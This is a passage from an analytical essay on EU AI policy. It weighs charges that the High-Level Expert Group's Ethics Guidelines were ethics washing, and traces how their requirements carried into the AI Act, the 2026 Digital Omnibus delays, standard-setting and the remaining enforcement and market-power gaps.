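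Besides citing the group's mandate, Smuha argues that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was speeding up its review of several of them, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. The second report partly supports her. In it, the group recommended the kind of mapping of existing laws that Access Now had asked for in April, and Access Now acknowledged in June that the group had taken up some of its most pressing concerns. By then, Access Now's main complaint was that the group cared most about getting AI used as widely and as soon as possible.

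In a 2018 article, "Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital", Floridi distinguished "hard ethics", which helps to make or change the law, from "soft ethics", which concerns what people ought to do over and above existing law. For example, a bank may be legally free to replace its telephone staff with a chatbot, but whether it should is a question of soft ethics. Floridi's soft ethics supplements the law, although critics often use similar words for voluntary codes that companies offer in place of regulation. The group took a view close to Floridi's when it wrote that ethical reflection can help "even after compliance with legally enforceable fundamental rights".

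The weakness of this defence is that it places soft ethics after legal compliance. Soft ethics is useful when the law is reasonably good and companies obey it. In Veale's strongest example, online advertising, the companies were not obeying the law, so it would be odd to begin with their duties beyond it.

Metzinger, Smuha and Access Now all thought that AI needed binding law as well as ethics. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether the work on ethics delayed it, and there is some evidence that it did. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would not be ready in time. The discussion was still on hold when the Guidelines came out the following April, so the group had to hurry its recommendations on binding law, which were due in June. Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited DIGITALEUROPE, but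 they attribute the delay to the Commission's tight deadline.

Smuha praised the pilot phase of the assessment list for "focusing on learning rather than rushing". A critic could fairly call that a delay too, though it is also sensible to try out a checklist before making parts of it compulsory. The delay was short. About three months after the group published the Guidelines, von der Leyen promised legislation. Any companies that hoped ethics would prevent a law were disappointed, but we can't tell from this whether any companies did hope for that.

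Metzinger also blamed politicians. He told Klöver and Fanta that they, too, put on ethics debates as a substitute for regulation, and in his op-ed he called such debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". After the White Paper, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a University of Vienna philosopher who was also a member of the group, asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf. In the piece, which first appeared in Tagesspiegel Background, they complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. If so, industry's hold over the group matters a little less, because the Commission was free to ignore the group's advice anyway. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine about universities, Metzinger still called the basic European idea exactly right.

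### Too much ethics

The Center for Data Innovation had the opposite complaint. Chivot argued that the group had accepted, without much evidence, the Commission's belief that trustworthy AI would give Europe a competitive advantage. She saw little sign that AI from elsewhere was untrustworthy, that Europeans were unusually good at making ethical AI, or that many customers would choose a product because it was "ethical-by-design". These are good objections, and they also apply to Metzinger, who also hoped that trustworthy technology would help Europe compete with the United States and China.

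Chivot, who opposed heavier regulation, made her most practical objection to the group's proposal that the Commission consider mandatory trustworthiness assessments for some private-sector AI systems. She wanted the assessments to be voluntary, with some protection from liability for companies that carried them out. The group was proposing to make part of its ethics compulsory, which is fairly strong evidence against the idea that it offered ethics only as an alternative to law. But Chivot also liked some of the group's advice, including its recommendation to avoid "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation", which DIGITALEUROPE is unlikely to have opposed.

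Binding law does not necessarily reflect industry's concerns less than voluntary ethics does. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared the Ethics Guidelines with the AI Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models that followed the Act in 2025. They severely criticise the EU's whole approach and repeat the charge that the Guidelines were ethics washing, but they found the two later documents "much more industry-oriented". The Guidelines made social and environmental wellbeing a requirement and asked for wide participation, while the code deals mostly with risk management and documentation. The study relied on a close reading of the three texts, so it cannot show who put the industry's concerns in them.

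## What the AI Act took from the group and which gaps remain

The AI Act binds companies and public bodies, so it gives both sides of this dispute a firmer basis for argument than the expert group's choice of verbs. EU institutions took five years to get from the Policy Recommendations to the Act.

### From White Paper to law

In its White Paper of 19 February 2020, the Commission proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI and a voluntary label for the rest. As part of its case for a law, it went through the seven requirements in the group's Ethics Guidelines and found that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

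An earlier draft, leaked in January 2020, had also floated a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places. The Commission dropped the idea before publication, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) called this change controversial in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Even in the leaked draft the ban was only an option, and officials preferred to rely on full implementation of the GDPR. If Europe enforces the GDPR poorly, as Veale argues, that approach offers little reassurance.

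The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and traced it to von der Leyen's 2019 promise. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found an earlier hint in a few cryptic sentences of a Commission paper for a leaders' meeting on 9 May 2019. That was seven weeks before the group published its Policy Recommendations, so the Commission may already have been planning a law when the group asked it to consider one.

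They also found that much of the draft's wording came from a 2008 decision on product safety. Under that model, a manufacturer typically checks its own product against set requirements, declares that it complies, and can then sell it anywhere in the EU. The expert group deserves neither credit nor blame for this choice, which probably shaped the Act more than anything in the Guidelines did. (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are less reliable on the group itself. They wrote that two-thirds of its members came from industry, which none of the counts by Metzinger, EUobserver and the Commission supports.)

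The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then spent three years amending the proposal. Their changes included a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### What carried over

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, with bans at the top and almost no new duties at the bottom. Both the expert group and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had favoured a risk-based approach, so the idea had more than one source.

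The link between the Guidelines and the rules for high-risk systems is easier to show. In the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal, the Commission stated that it had derived these rules from the Guidelines, after more than 350 organisations had tried them out in the pilot phase. The match is fairly close:

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) |
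| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance (10), with privacy mostly left to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Instructions for those who use the system (13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (10) |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None in Articles 8 to 15 |
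| Accountability | Technical documentation (11) and automatic logs (12) |

Recital 27 of the Act lists all seven requirements from the Guidelines but describes the Guidelines as non-binding. It encourages people to draw on them when writing standards and codes of conduct, but recitals explain a law and create no duties. Article 95 provides for voluntary codes, which can cover the Guidelines and environmental sustainability. The sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being, therefore remains about as voluntary as it was in 2019.

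Several of the Policy Recommendations also have counterparts in the Act. The group asked policymakers to consider traceability and oversight before use, and the Act requires logs and an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. The Act also includes narrower versions of the group's proposed ban on mass scoring and its demand that AI systems identify themselves. This counts against Veale's point about weak verbs, because officials whom the group told to "consider" new duties wrote some of them into law.

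Where the AI Act meets one of Veale's objections, civil society groups and members of the European Parliament had asked for much the same thing, so it would be wrong to read the Act as a reply to him. His objections are still useful for judging the Act.

| Veale's concern | What the Act provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When not to use AI | Nine bans | A duty to consider alternatives to AI |
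| Affected people | Impact assessments, complaints, an advisory forum | A duty to consult them |
| Enforcement | A duty to fund authorities, and large fines | Authorities that were ready on time |
| Infrastructure and power | Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Limits on tracking and market power |

### Banned uses and unnecessary ones

The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

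Most of the bans have limits. Employers may still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for certain victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or to find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, although the expert group had asked for strict rules on surveillance in this area.

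Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the draft AI Act's bans on manipulation would do very little. The Commission's examples were an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel and a talking doll that encourages dangerous games, which they said "border on the fantastical". The draft covered only deliberate distortion of someone's behaviour, and only if it was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. They objected that such harm often builds up gradually, and that few vendors would admit the distortion was deliberate.

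The final text improves on this by also covering systems that distort behaviour, whatever their makers intended. But the harm must now be "significant", which may be just as hard to prove. Legislators also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, after Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius questioned why it applied only to public authorities.

None of this helps the town with the long waiting list for social housing. Its ranking system might count as high-risk, and the town might then have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. It would have to describe how it plans to use the system, who might suffer and what it would do about that. Nobody would have to ask whether the town needed the system at all. The closest requirement to Veale's question is in the GDPR, which in risky cases requires an assessment of whether processing people's data is necessary and proportionate.

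Training could also help staff recognise a bad use of AI. The Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development.

### The people affected

The impact assessment in Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These organisations must name the groups likely to be affected but do not have to consult them. A recital recommends involving the groups' representatives "where appropriate". Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which is weaker than the "co-creation" that the expert group recommended.

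Anyone can complain to a national authority under Article 85, an option absent from the 2021 draft. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

The Act also sets up an advisory forum whose membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. In principle, this is an improvement on the expert group. However, the five permanent members are the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and Europe's three main standards bodies. Trade unions have no guaranteed seat. Veale's "low-level experts" can complain and may be invited to advise, but the Act provides no money for them to do either.

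### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

Article 70 fills a gap the group left by requiring Member States to give their authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources, and to report on these every two years. But the GDPR already contained a similar duty when Veale complained that nobody was enforcing it.

Member States were supposed to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Many missed that date, and the technical standards that companies needed were also late. In November 2025, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the rules. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, Parliament approved it on 16 June, the Council approved it on 29 June, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were originally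 due to apply.

The main dates for the Act are now:

- **2 February 2025:** The first eight bans apply.
- **2 August 2025:** Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply.
- **2 August 2026:** Transparency duties apply, and the Commission can enforce the rules on models.
- **2 December 2026:** A ninth ban applies, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
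- **2 December 2027:** Rules apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". This is the best evidence that Veale was right to worry about enforcement. The delay affects the part of the law that most needs regulators, and it also postpones the impact assessments in Article 27.

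Companies may also benefit from delaying compliance. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

The Omnibus does strengthen one regulator, the Commission's AI Office. The Office is now solely responsible for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, impose fines and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. When a national authority asks it to investigate a suspected breach, it must reply within four months.

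The European Parliament and Council also wrote that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the funding still has to be secured. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that from August 2026 the Office shares enforcement with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

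Some critics think the Omnibus did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Her complaint is partly compatible with Veale's, because a law can impose heavy requirements on companies that try to comply and still do little about those that don't.

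### Who writes the details

A company that makes a high-risk system has to turn phrases such as "appropriate" human oversight into engineering decisions. It will usually do this by following standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. If it follows an officially recognised standard, it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the draft AI Act gave private organisations a large role in setting standards, and that most providers of high-risk systems would assess themselves. The draft contained pages of rules for independent assessors, but companies would rarely need one except for biometric systems and products that already required external checks. The final Act calls for balanced representation in standards work but leaves most of this system in place.

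According to *AI Act*, a timetable from the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines for this work in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the first harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out, and the rest were still under development.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also worried that the draft Act could block national laws. It imposed most of its duties on high-risk systems but harmonised the marketing of all AI systems. EU law could therefore stop a country from limiting the carbon footprint of an ordinary AI product, even though the EU had set no limit of its own. The final Act defines AI more narrowly and lets countries pass stricter rules to protect workers and to restrict remote biometric identification. Otherwise, its first recital confirms their reading, since it rules out national restrictions that the Act does not explicitly authorise.

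### Models, data and market power

Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties apply at an earlier stage than the expert group's proposals did, because they start with the model's developer and cover some of the data used to build it.

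A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Independent experts drafted it with input from more than a thousand interested parties, including the model makers. Oleart and Flores Moleón point out that, under the code, companies write their own safety frameworks and define the level of risk they will accept, while the AI Office supervises. The code does not create the same legal presumption as a harmonised standard. But by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for these models, so for now companies have a good deal of say in what the law means for them.

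The Act does much less about the tracking and experimentation that Veale described. Most online advertising is not on its list of high-risk uses, though targeted job adverts are. A company that tests two versions of a page on millions of users will usually have no new duties under the Act, unless the test involves prohibited manipulation.

The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law for the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers", covers some of this. It bars them from combining personal data across their services without consent. It also requires some of them to make their services work with competitors' products, which is close to what Veale wanted on interoperability. But the law applies to listed types of service, such as search engines, operating systems and online advertising, and general-purpose AI models are not a category of their own. Nor does it stop gatekeepers from experimenting on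 their own users. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that readers must understand the AI Act together with this law and several others, so it would be unfair to blame the AI Act alone for every gap.

Other experts share the concern about power. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, researchers and others between April and June 2024. They used a two-round Policy Delphi, a survey method meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. In the first round, each expert chose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten. The most common choice, picked by 55% of the experts, was the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies, together with the threat of regulatory capture.

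That is 12 of 22 people, and because the option combined two problems, the figure doesn't show how many were worried about capture in particular. Only three of the 29 experts worked in industry. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, which is consistent with a concern about capture. The experts rated resources for enforcement highest among six factors that might keep the Act effective as technology changes. One expert made Veale's first point, that what European societies need may sometimes involve AI, "but in many aspects, it may not".

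### Did the Guidelines prepare the way for law?

The Guidelines' defenders can make a good case. The group agreed on seven requirements, hundreds of organisations tested them, and the Commission turned most of them into legal duties backed by fines. The voluntary stage may have made it easier to legislate, because companies find it harder to call a requirement impossible after testing it themselves.

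Oleart and Flores Moleón agree that the texts are connected, and describe "a gradual evolution rather than a rupture". They coded the Guidelines, the Act and the code of practice on eight dimensions, including the future each text presents as desirable, the actors it makes responsible and the risks it identifies. They think the emphasis moved from ethical debate towards documents and procedures, which is partly why they call the later texts more industry-oriented. The Act, for example, assigns responsibility to generic "providers and deployers" and does not mention the large technology companies.

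Their comparison is slightly too harsh on the Act. They write that the Act never acknowledges the environmental impact of AI, but it requires makers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, and Article 95 mentions sustainability. They also chose the Guidelines as their starting point. If they had started from the Policy Recommendations, which contain many proposals for getting more AI into use, the Act would have looked like less of a change.

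The AI Act made some of the expert group's seven requirements compulsory for high-risk systems, including ones that are easier to document. Companies must log what such a system does, test its accuracy and name the person who oversees it. The requirement that a system be good for society is harder to document in a technical file, and it stayed voluntary.
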